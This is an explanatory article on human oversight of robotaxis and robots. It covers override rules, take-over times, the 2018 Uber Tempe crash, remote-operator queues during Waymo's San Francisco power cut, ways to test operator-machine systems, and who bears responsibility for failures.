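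The terrain also helps, because it is fixed and mapped. A robotaxi beside a school bus can't know in advance where a child will run, and it may have to brake before the child is visible. A last-moment override is therefore a good defence against hazards that the software can measure and predict, but a robotaxi needs a rule that makes it stop earlier, in response to the school bus's signals.

Intervening late also limits how long the machine can intervene wrongly. If the system acts for a few seconds of an hour-long F-16 flight, the pilot has control for the rest of it. A robot arm that blends its own plan into every movement may make smaller corrections, but it has many more opportunities to work against a person who knows what she is doing.

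### Refusing to go and refusing to stop

It makes sense to require less agreement to stop a robotaxi than to move it. A stopped robotaxi that refuses to drive past a bus usually causes only a delay, but one that refuses to stop while moving may take away the operator's last way of preventing an injury. If either the operator or the software can keep the car stopped, but both must agree before it moves, a mistake by one of them is not enough to send it past a bus.

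In Austin, this rule would have kept the car where it was as long as its sensors still showed active signals, whatever the operator answered. In the cases behind the recall, the car would have needed an operator's approval before moving out of the way. The rule would still fail if the software and the operator were both wrong, for example because a blurred camera image had misled them.

It also creates more requests. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so asking an operator at every one would take a lot of staff time. The car needs to ask only if it plans to move while the signals still appear to be active, which should be rare if the software works properly. The company could also use a sudden rise in such requests to detect that a new software version had changed something, perhaps before the first citation arrived.

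Stopping isn't always the safer command. An operator who sees a hazard on delayed video might tell a car to stop when it has just reached a railway crossing. At 10 mph, the car needs a little over two seconds to travel the 10 metres needed to clear the tracks. It should finish crossing, stop immediately on the other side and tell the operator why it didn't stop sooner. A designer can list such places in advance and limit how far or how long the car may continue, so that it can delay the operator's command but not refuse it.

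Designers also have to decide in advance what "stop" means for each machine. A fixed-wing drone might circle at a safe height, and a surgical robot holding a bleeding vessel closed should freeze without letting go.

The same question can arise for a whole fleet. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's school buses were running, and CBS News reports that the company refused. Waymo was confident that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers did. Koopman estimated, in what he called a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's cars might commit about ten times as many violations as human drivers.

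Waymo published no numbers to support its claim, and Koopman describes his own estimate as rough, so neither settles the matter. But Waymo could have reduced the risk without withdrawing every car. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers on board or using the buses' online tracking data to avoid the buses. He also asked whether people outside the company should take part in the decision to stop operating. Waymo was judging its own software, and it had already announced a fix that did not end the violations.

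## Calling the operator in and sharing one operator among many machines

Rules for weighing an operator's answer help only if an operator is available and understands the scene. Both conditions become harder to meet as machines improve. If a car rarely needs help, its operator will probably be doing something else when a request arrives, and a company with reliable cars will want each operator to serve more of them.

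### What the operator has to rebuild

A handover passes control from machine to human or back. Someone who has been driving for ten minutes already knows about the motorcycle behind and the bus that keeps stopping ahead. An operator who joins when the car stops has to work out where the car is, what it is doing and what is about to happen. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Military aviation was already using the term when Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, published her model of it in 1995. She divided it into perceiving the parts of a scene, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do next.

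Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a delivery van. The operator has to see the van, understand that it is unloading, not waiting at a light, and predict that its driver may step back into the lane with a parcel. One clear picture may be enough to see the van, but predicting the driver's next move usually takes a few seconds of video.

She also has to know what the machine will do next. If she doesn't know that the car will pull out as soon as she approves its plan, she may approve it while still looking for the driver. When she gives control back, she also needs to know whether the car will wait or drive off.

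Waymo's operators, whom it calls agents, answer a request and then return to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, so their next request will probably come from a car they have not been following. Sending them a recording of the last few seconds before the stop, along with the live picture, can help. Zoox's tool shows operators what the robotaxi's software detects by sight and sound and its planned actions, according to Zoox's letter to Senator Markey.

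### How long it takes to take over

Most evidence on handovers comes from drivers in simulators. Researchers measure take-over time from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average times from 129 studies. The overall average is about 2.7 seconds, but published averages range from 0.87 seconds, for people braking at an obvious red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, for people given a one-minute countdown.

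Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each condition matters. Their baseline is an urgent situation in a highly automated car. An alert sounds while the driver is looking away from the road, with nothing in their hands and no other traffic around.

| Change from the baseline | Predicted average |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
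| There is other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Urgency affects response time the most, probably because people who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Someone who responds slowly may therefore have been able to respond faster. People also responded about a second sooner the second time they met a take-over situation, so experiments that repeat the task many times may underestimate how long an operator needs for a rare take-over.

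Average takeover times hide the slow responses that cause crashes. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the system. Solar Daily reports that the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, the car would have covered between 59 and about 800 metres before the driver took over. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Neville Stanton said that designers must allow for this full range, not just the mean or median.

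As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all takeovers take less than 2.5 seconds and a few take much longer, with all the times following a lognormal curve (standard deviation 0.5 on the natural-log scale). The average is then 2.8 seconds.

| Time the machine allows | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 36% |
| 6 s | 4% |
| 8 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

A designer who rounded the average up to 3 seconds would allow too little time in more than a third of cases. Even the last row may be too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone eventually responds. Zhang and colleagues note that studies often leave people who never responded out of the average. They also warn that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

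People can take over quickly but badly. In some experiments, people with little time to take over braked or steered dangerously hard. Someone who touches the brake has reacted, but may not have understood the scene.

These times are hard to apply directly to remote operators. An operator waiting at a console may react sooner than a driver with a newspaper, but the company first has to assign the request and load the video. The operator also has not felt the movement or heard the sounds that might have warned a person in the car. A machine that needs a remote operator to take over within a few seconds therefore depends on conditions these experiments did not test.

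### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. She had a full set of controls and no network delay, but she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and cameras.

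| Seconds before impact | The car | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
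| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian early but did not determine where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk unless it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

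Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the employee could take over, but she got no alert that it had begun. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

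The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding. To stop in time, the driver had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. Nineteen minutes earlier, the same driver had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. If it had come at first detection, a similar response might have narrowly prevented the crash.

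But the software did not recognise an emergency at first detection. If it had sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify, the employee would probably have heard so many that she stopped taking them seriously. Uber avoided these false alarms by relying on her to notice hazards without an alert, and she was doing that badly.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking during tests because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In a later closed-course test, a standard car with that braking either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. A camera could show whether staff were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

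The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The employee in Tempe was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

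Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 500 hours. An employee who looks away for a minute will miss a mistake about once in 30,000 times, so nearly every glance at the phone will seem harmless. If the software improves to one mistake every 5,000 hours, looking away will seem even safer, and the employee will get even less practice at recovering. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

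Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine has not raised an alarm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, people with a computer aid missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed some of its wrong prompts even though their instruments contradicted it. An operator who only approves a robotaxi's proposed route could make the same mistakes even while watching the screen.

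More automation can therefore improve routine performance but make people worse at handling failures. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found both effects when they combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, workload also fell, but people lost situation awareness. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

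Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how rare and how serious failures are. Suppose a robot task takes 60 seconds with modest automation and 40 with more, but the operator recovers from 90 percent of failures with the first system and only 60 percent with the second. If each unrecovered failure takes an hour to repair, the extra automation saves time as long as fewer than one task in 54 fails. If repairs take 100 hours, fewer than one task in 5,400 must fail. No time saving would justify more deaths, so an assessor should treat deaths and injuries separately.

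After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Remote operators' schedules vary a lot. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, according to the companies' letters to Markey.

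Breaks help with tiredness, but failures remain rare. Airport security services deal with the rarity of real weapons by inserting images of fake ones into X-ray scans, so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking. A robotaxi company could also add recorded scenes containing known hazards to the requests its operators receive, provided that their answers to these tests are never sent to a car.

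Waymo's operators avoid the employee's problem because they answer requests instead of watching an uneventful drive. This keeps them busy, but they know nothing about the car when a request arrives and have to work out the situation from the beginning each time. Continuous monitoring preserves some awareness but encourages complacency.

### How many machines one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can serve at an acceptable level of performance. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple way to estimate it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it right:

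fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. The operator helps each of the ten robots for a minute in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

That works only if the robots take turns. If they need help at random moments, several may call at once while at other times none do. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which the nine minutes and the one minute are averages, and individual times vary widely.

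| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min |
| 10 | 83% | 2 min |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min |

With ten robots, each one waits about two minutes for one minute of help, although the operator is free 17 percent of the time. The formula also ignores the time the operator needs to work out what each robot was doing. If that takes 20 seconds per robot, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75, and the average wait with ten robots doubles to four minutes, because every delay for one robot also delays those behind it.

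Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such waits to predictions for uncrewed aircraft in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). This reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 percent, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. A slow operator may therefore need a better display more than a faster way to enter commands.

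Some machines can wait longer for an operator than others. A warehouse robot can stand still for two minutes, but a robotaxi that did so in a junction would block traffic. An operator may therefore be able to safely serve far fewer machines than it would take to keep her fully occupied.

### Seventy operators for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. It provided more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 agents always on duty, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so they can spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

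It is hard to judge from that ratio whether 70 agents are enough, because Waymo keeps the rate of requests confidential. Suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and each makes one request an hour that takes an agent 30 seconds. The requests would add up to 25 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy 25 agents full time and leave the other 45 as a comfortable reserve.

If the rate rises to four requests per vehicle per hour, there are 12,000 requests an hour and the company needs 100 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400, so the queue grows by 3,600 requests every hour. After one hour, a car that joins the end of the queue will wait about 26 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the agents need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

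A queue of this kind can appear suddenly. At 2.5 times the ordinary rate, the 70 agents can still keep up on average, although some cars will wait. At three times the rate, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. The managers of an operator centre that has coped well for months may therefore have had no warning of how it will fail.

The real figures could be better or worse than these. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars resolve a vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. This reduces the load if those requests then disappear from the queue. But the company assigns each request only to an agent with the right certification. If only 20 of the 70 agents can answer a particular kind of question, a surge in those questions will overwhelm them while the other 50 are free.

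### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut across a large part of San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no power at one point. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

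Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut caused a surge of confirmation requests and a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

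Bloomberg's report independently confirms that cars stopped in traffic, but the evidence for the backlog comes from Waymo. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters story, also relies on Waymo's statement for the backlog. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many agents were on duty.

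The number of crossings alone does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the total would have been 58 hours of work. Seventy agents could have finished that within an hour, and the power cut lasted longer. The requests must have come in shorter bursts, taken longer to answer or gone to fewer agents, or other requests must have added to the load. For example, cars stuck in the resulting traffic may have needed help getting out.

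Fan-out and the queueing model both assume that one machine's need for help does not make another's more likely. A power cut violates that assumption, because every car that reaches a dark traffic signal has the same problem. Enough spare staff for an ordinary busy evening might not be enough for a power cut.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If car A cannot move until car B does, answering A's request first wastes the agent's time. Agents who receive each car as a separate case may not see this, so someone needs a map of the whole jam and the authority to decide which car moves first.

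Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Cummings, who had studied waiting times for aircraft operators, argued in the Reuters story that the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation. The line between software and operations is not so clear here, though, because the software controlled when the cars requested help and management chose how many people would be available to respond.

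Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests when operators are least able to handle them. It also removes a human check, so it is safe only if the cars handle these junctions well without one. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, which is encouraging evidence, but Waymo does not say how many they crossed without contacting an operator.

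Companies can also limit demand. Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. One answer could also serve many cars. If an experienced operator confirmed that the signals in a district were out, every car there could follow the rule for a four-way stop. But a wrong answer would reach every car too, so each car would still have to check its own junction for pedestrians and police officers directing traffic.

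### When a request is worth making

Asking for help is an action with costs and benefits of its own. A machine should ask if:

expected loss the answer prevents > cost of waiting + cost of the operator's time

Suppose a car at an unlit traffic light calculates a 2 percent chance that its plan to cross is wrong, and a mistake would mean a loss of 200 units. Crossing without help has an expected loss of 4 units. An operator would catch three-quarters of the mistakes, so her answer reduces the expected loss by 3 units. If she answers in 10 seconds, each second of delay loses 0.1 units, and her time is valued at 0.5 units, then asking uses 1.5 units in total. Asking is worthwhile because this is less than the 3 units it saves.

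The same request stops being worthwhile once the wait exceeds 25 seconds. In a ten-minute backlog, waiting loses 60 units to prevent a loss of 3. Crossing without an answer still has an expected loss of 4, so turning right and taking another route is better if that loses only 3. Cars therefore need the current waiting time and something useful to do without an answer.

A car that accounts only for its own delay will still request help too often. If ten other cars are waiting behind it for the same operator, a 30-second request adds five minutes to their combined wait. The company can include this added delay in the cost of the operator's time, which then rises as the queue grows. It can also prioritize the requests where waiting does the most harm, so that a car blocking a fire engine does not wait behind a parked one.

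The timing of a request also matters. A car travelling at 25 mph that requests help 200 metres before a junction gives the operator about 18 seconds to answer before it arrives. If it requests help only after stopping, it has to wait for as long as the operator takes to answer. But early requests are more likely to be unnecessary, because the situation may become clear as the car approaches. Waymo seems to accept this trade-off, since its cars can request help even when they are able to proceed, and they usually resolve the question themselves. This works well as long as withdrawn requests don't take up an operator's attention.

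The machine's estimate of its own uncertainty also has to be accurate. *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, addresses this for robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The researchers first run the model on example situations with known answers to see how low the correct option's score tends to fall, and they use this to set a cutoff. The robot then keeps every option that scores above the cutoff. If one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. A designer can set the cutoff so that the robot keeps the correct option in, say, 90 percent of cases.

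This guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples. A city where a third of the lights have gone out probably does not, so the robot might ask for help far too often or not often enough. The method is also applied to one robot at a time and does not account for how many others are waiting.

Ryan Hoque and colleagues studied the shared queue in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022). Their software ranks robots by how urgently they need a person and assigns the available people accordingly, while the robots learn from the help they receive. They tested it with 100 simulated robots, and with four real robot arms that two people supervised remotely. They judged each rule for assigning people by how well the fleet performed for the human effort it used. With the same number of people, which robots got help made a significant difference.

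Motional's record suggests that learning from operators' help can reduce later requests. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 percent after the company improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid objects. These are shares, not counts, so other requests may also have grown. If the easy requests disappear first, operators will be interrupted less often, but their remaining cases will be harder on average and they will have fewer routine ones to practise on.

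### What handling time rewards

Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Motional tracks whether its operators complete a request and how long they take to connect and resolve it. Both measures are reasonable because a late answer can block a street and a wrong one can send a car past a school bus. But people under time pressure tend to act on less evidence, so a target for one measure affects the other.

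In the illustration with 12,000 requests an hour, cutting the handling time from 30 to 20 seconds would let 70 agents answer up to 12,600 an hour, which would prevent the backlog. But if hurrying raised the agents' error rate from 1 to 3 percent, the company would get 360 wrong answers an hour instead of 120. That might be acceptable if the question is whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat, but not if it is whether children are boarding a bus.

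Speed is also easier to measure. A computer can record the length of every interaction, but someone has to establish the right answer to judge correctness. Waymo's team leads review a sample of events. If such a sample covered one answer in 50, an agent who made ten mistakes in a week would have an 18 percent chance of having at least one of them reviewed, while every slow answer would appear in the records. Agents would then have reason to hurry even if their managers cared more about accuracy.

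Waymo also decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and makes them retrain before they return. This creates the opposite pressure, which might make an agent take longer or avoid a difficult answer. It could also discourage agents from reporting their own mistakes, and the company needs those reports because its sample will miss most mistakes.

A company can reduce this conflict by setting different time targets for different questions. It could exclude from those targets any case that an operator passes to a more senior colleague, so that operators aren't penalized for admitting they can't tell. It could also review every answer that would move a car against the evidence of its own sensors, however quickly the operator gave it. During a surge, taking cars off the road is safer than asking operators to hurry, because a shorter queue gets the remaining cars faster answers without reducing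 the time operators have to look.

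## Testing the arrangement and assigning responsibility

Even with good displays and sensible time targets, a company may not know whether its operators catch the errors that matter. Successful trips are weak evidence, because most of them didn't need a human to catch an error. An assessor therefore has to create errors deliberately, where they can't hurt anyone, and record how the operator and the machine respond.

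### A test procedure

The assessor starts by listing the failures that the operator and machine must catch and how often they must catch each one. For a robotaxi, the list might include passing a school bus with its stop arms out, entering a closed lane and stopping on a railway crossing. Setting the list in advance prevents anyone from deciding later that a missed failure was unimportant.

The participants should be people who will operate the system. If a company has several operator centres, the assessor should test people from each, including some near the end of a shift. Tests of an assistive robot arm should include people with motor impairments. The engineers who built the system are poor substitutes because they know which situations it handles badly.

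The assessor should then test each operator under all 12 combinations of three delays, two deadlines and two workloads, in a random order so that practice and tiredness don't favour any one combination. The delays should come from recordings of the real network, because operators get used to a steady delay more easily than to one that keeps changing.

To test workload, the assessor can recreate a real surge in requests. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the area of the December 2025 San Francisco power cut at some point between noon and 11 pm. If each had sent a request at the same moment, and each request took 30 seconds to handle, 70 agents would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. If only 20 agents had the right certification, they would have needed about 21 minutes.

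In some trials, the machine should propose something wrong, such as a path through a closed lane, to test whether the operator rejects it. In others, the test software should change an operator's correct answer to a wrong one before it reaches the machine, to test whether the machine detects the error. Some trials should give the operator and the machine the same poor picture, to measure how often it misleads both.

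The assessor also has to decide how often to insert errors. If one request in five contains an error, operators will start looking for errors, and the test will overstate how many they catch at work. Testing at a realistic rate takes much longer. With one error per 200 requests and 60 requests an hour, operators must work for about 333 hours to encounter 100 errors. Running some sessions at each rate would show how much vigilance falls when errors are rare.

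The assessor should measure collisions, delays and other outcomes, as well as how many errors the operator and machine recover from and how many correct commands the machine blocks.

| Result | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands stopped, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Correct commands blocked, out of 950 | 95 | 10 |

Design A stops 10 more wrong commands but also 85 more correct ones. It is better only if a wrong command that gets through does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a correct one that is stopped. That is easily true beside a school bus, but probably not for a robot arm sorting blocks.

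Operators can rate their sense of control in a questionnaire and their workload on the NASA-TLX. The assessor should compare those ratings with how often operators succeeded when they tried to overrule the machine. They should also run the same tasks with the operator alone and, where it is safe, with the machine alone, since two competent controllers can do worse together than either does separately.

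### What ten operators can show

Few published experiments are this thorough. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers ran no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. Among the studies with more than two participants, the median was 10. Many papers used measures designed for their own task, and the field has no common benchmark, so it is hard to compare methods from different laboratories. The survey covered three general robotics publications and left out the main conference on human-robot interaction, where user studies may be larger.

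Ten people can be enough to detect a large, consistent benefit. If help made no difference to speed, the chance of all ten finishing faster with it would be 1 in 1,024. But a test with ten people provides very little information about rare errors.

Suppose ten operators complete a test and none makes a serious error. Let *p* be the share of all such operators who would make one in this test. The chance that ten randomly chosen operators all avoid one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, the assessor sets this chance to 5 percent:

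(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If none of ten operators makes a serious error, the result is therefore still compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to about 26 percent. If one of the ten does, that upper limit rises to 39 percent.

| Operators tested, none with a serious error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
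| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Giving each operator more trials helps less than it seems to, because answers from the same operator are not fully independent. If ten operators each answer 100 requests without a serious error, and stable differences between operators account for a tenth of the variation in errors, the 1,000 answers provide as much evidence as roughly 92 independent ones. The highest plausible error rate per answer is then about 3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if all 1,000 answers were independent.

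Comparing two designs can take even more people. If 10 percent of operators err with one design and 5 percent with the other, an assessor needs about 430 operators in each group to detect the difference reliably. If each person tries both designs, the assessor needs fewer people, but still far more than ten.

Few laboratories can recruit hundreds of trained operators, but small tests can still find common failures and show why they happen. A company's own record of real requests to operators is better evidence about rare failures, if someone checks a large random sample of the operators' answers.

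### Why simulated operators flatter a system

Simulated operators are cheap and don't tire, so researchers can run thousands of trials with them. But simulated operators' errors are often random, independent and equally likely in every direction, which makes them unusually easy to correct.

Suppose a simulated operator aims a gripper at a cup, and each reading of her command is off by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. Software that averages 25 readings cuts the error to about 2 centimetres because the random errors mostly cancel out. A real operator whose camera angle makes the cup look 10 centimetres closer than it is will still be 10 centimetres off after 25 readings. Testing only with the simulated operator would therefore overstate how accurate the software is for her.

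The results are even less informative if the simulation generates commands with the same noisy-rational model that the software uses to interpret them, because the software's assumptions about the operator are then correct by design. Random noise also can't reproduce how real operators stop steering or resist when they get help.

Simulation remains a good way to find failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis, for example, used it to find bottle positions that made a shared-autonomy system fail even with a nearly perfect user. Failure with such an easy operator is a real warning, though success is only weak evidence that the system works. Simulated operators become more realistic if researchers build them from recordings of real people and then check them against different people.

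### Meaningful human control

A good test result does not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They treat the machine, the people who work with it and the organisation around them as one system that must meet two conditions.

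The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must have understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

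Neither condition requires anyone to steer. A car that stops for a school bus on its own can satisfy the tracking condition. Approving every action does not satisfy the tracing condition if the person approving them doesn't understand them.

The conditions apply to someone who answers a single question, such as the remote agent in Austin who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. The car had reason to wait because children might cross the road. An assessor can test tracking by changing only the facts behind that reason, for example by showing the car the same bus with its stop arms out and then folded in. The Waymo responded to the stop arms until it got the agent's answer, then drove on although they were still out. Tests of tracking should therefore include wrong answers from the remote agent, since one was enough to stop the car responding to the reason to wait.

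The tracing condition is harder to establish. The agent saw a question and some view of the scene. Waymo's training covers what its software can do, so the agent may have known that "No" could send the car past the bus. Whoever wrote the question probably knew this too, but could not see the street. A manager might have known how often agents get such questions wrong. If nobody understood enough of this to answer for the result, the condition is not met, even though many people contributed to the decision.

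A company can make tracing easier by showing the agent what the car will do after each answer. It can also name a manager who receives the error rate for each type of question and can withdraw a question that agents often get wrong.

One criticism is that the definition doesn't establish whose reasons count. A passenger may want to arrive on time, the company may want to keep the street clear, and parents want the car to wait. If the designer can choose among these, almost any behaviour responds to somebody's reasons. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020) by ordering reasons according to how close they are to the action. Someone's intention to get the car moving is close, while society's reasons for having traffic laws are further away. A designer then has to state whose reasons the system should follow, and how close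 to the action those reasons should be.

The reply makes the choice explicit but leaves it to the designer. Texas law has settled it for the school bus, but no such rule covers how an assistive arm should behave if its user wants it to move fast and a carer wants it to move slowly.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

People can also stop tracing responsibility too soon. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

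One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut and made the accident worse. Early accounts put much of the blame on them, although the control room had misled them.

The aftermath of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The employee in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had been distracted, so she was not merely a scapegoat, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber's risk assessment and oversight.

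Remote agents could easily end up in the same position, because software records who gave each answer, while the effects of a poor picture or a confusing question are harder to see. The companies respond to mistakes differently. Waymo decertifies the agent until they retrain. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, the company counsels the agent, has them practise on a simulation of the event, and dismisses them if the problem persists or is severe enough. Interiano writes that Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or processes.

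To help distinguish an individual's mistake from a bad design, a company can show other agents the same recorded scene and question. If six of ten also answer wrongly, retraining the first agent will not fix the problem. If all ten answer correctly, the first agent may need help, though the company should still find out whether that agent had less time or a worse picture.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate committee in February 2026, "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. On this view, the company is responsible whether the software or the agent made the mistake, so an injured person does not have to work out which one did, though the company still has to find out to prevent another mistake.

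### What Waymo's audit checked

Outside auditors can check some of this. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days at a remote assistance site, and confirmed that the program followed a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving.

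An audit like this can find missing training or poor access controls. But neither of Waymo's descriptions mentions measuring how often agents answer correctly, or how often the cars catch a wrong answer. The letter describes a visit to one of Waymo's four sites. The standard also came from the industry, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions.

The wrong answer in Austin came two months after the announcement. It doesn't show the auditors made a mistake, because an agent can follow every procedure and still misread a picture. Auditors could measure accuracy by checking 3,000 randomly chosen answers from Waymo's logs against the recordings. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.1 percent, provided the recordings are good enough to establish the right answer.

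### Why companies don't publish how often humans help

All seven companies that Markey questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. In its letter, Waymo calls the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argues that the number of requests isn't material to its software's performance, because the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility says that its rate keeps changing and that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro warns that publishing operational details could create security vulnerabilities.

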